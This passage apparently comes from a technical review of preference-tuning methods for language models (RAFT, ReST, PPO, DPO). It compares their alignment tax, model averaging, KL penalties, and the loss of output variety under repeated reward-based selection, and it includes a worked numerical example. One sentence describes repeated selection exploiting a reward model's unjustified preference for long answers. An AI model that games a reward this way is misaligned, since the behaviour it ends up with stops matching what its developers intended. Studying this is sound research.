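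Mixing pretraining data back in did worse than averaging on two of the three groups of tests, even with four times as much pretraining data as preference data. Lin and colleagues think this is because the added data covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining set. Restoring old samples worked better for Llama 2-Chat, but those samples came from the same kind of task as the lost skill.

Averaging also helped after PPO and DPO, so the tax isn't specific to filtering. It is less clear whether filtering has a smaller tax. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that ReST has a lower tax than PPO because PPO's BLEU score dropped, but BLEU measured performance on the translation task that both methods trained on, not other abilities.

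Dong and colleagues provide slightly better evidence from dialogue. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the PPO model's perplexity from 4.16 to 4.47, while the perplexity of RAFT with 8 candidates stayed between 3.92 and 3.95 with or without a penalty. Perplexity on dialogue is still a narrow measure, and neither team tested GRPO.

### What repeated selection does to variety

Each round of selection changes the distribution from which the next round samples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated curation raises a model's expected reward and shrinks the variance of the reward towards zero. The paper also analyses what happens when each round includes some real data.

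The earlier example had two answers with rewards of 1 and 2 and starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Repeated reward weighting pushes the probability of the better answer towards 1. The variance of the reward rises from 0.09 to about 0.25, when the two answers are almost equally likely, and then falls towards zero.

Now suppose that a share $\lambda$ of each training set is real data, in which the better answer still appears 10% of the time. If $p$ is the current probability of the better answer, the next one is

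$$p' = 0.1\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The probability then settles at a level below 1:

| Real data in each round | Final probability of the better answer | Final variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.19 |

Mixing in real data preserves variety but limits the reward, and it has little effect when it makes up only about 1% of the dataset, as in ReST's unfiltered dataset. Outputs count as better only in the sense that the reward model scores them higher. If the reward model has an unjustified preference for long answers, repeated selection will make nearly all the answers long.

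A KL penalty with a fixed reference model has an effect similar to that of real data. In this example, the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $\beta=1$ gives the better answer a probability of 23%, however long training continues. PPO with this penalty therefore has a limit that repeated filtering lacks, although engineers can stop filtering after a few rounds.

In practice, training may end long before variety disappears. RAFT with 32 candidates and a temperature of 1.0 produced text with slightly more varied vocabulary than the SFT model's, while PPO's was about as varied as the SFT model's. Measures of vocabulary can, however, miss a loss of variety among responses to the same prompt. The closest evidence on GRPO comes from Xiong and colleagues, who found that RAFT++ lost entropy faster than GRPO.
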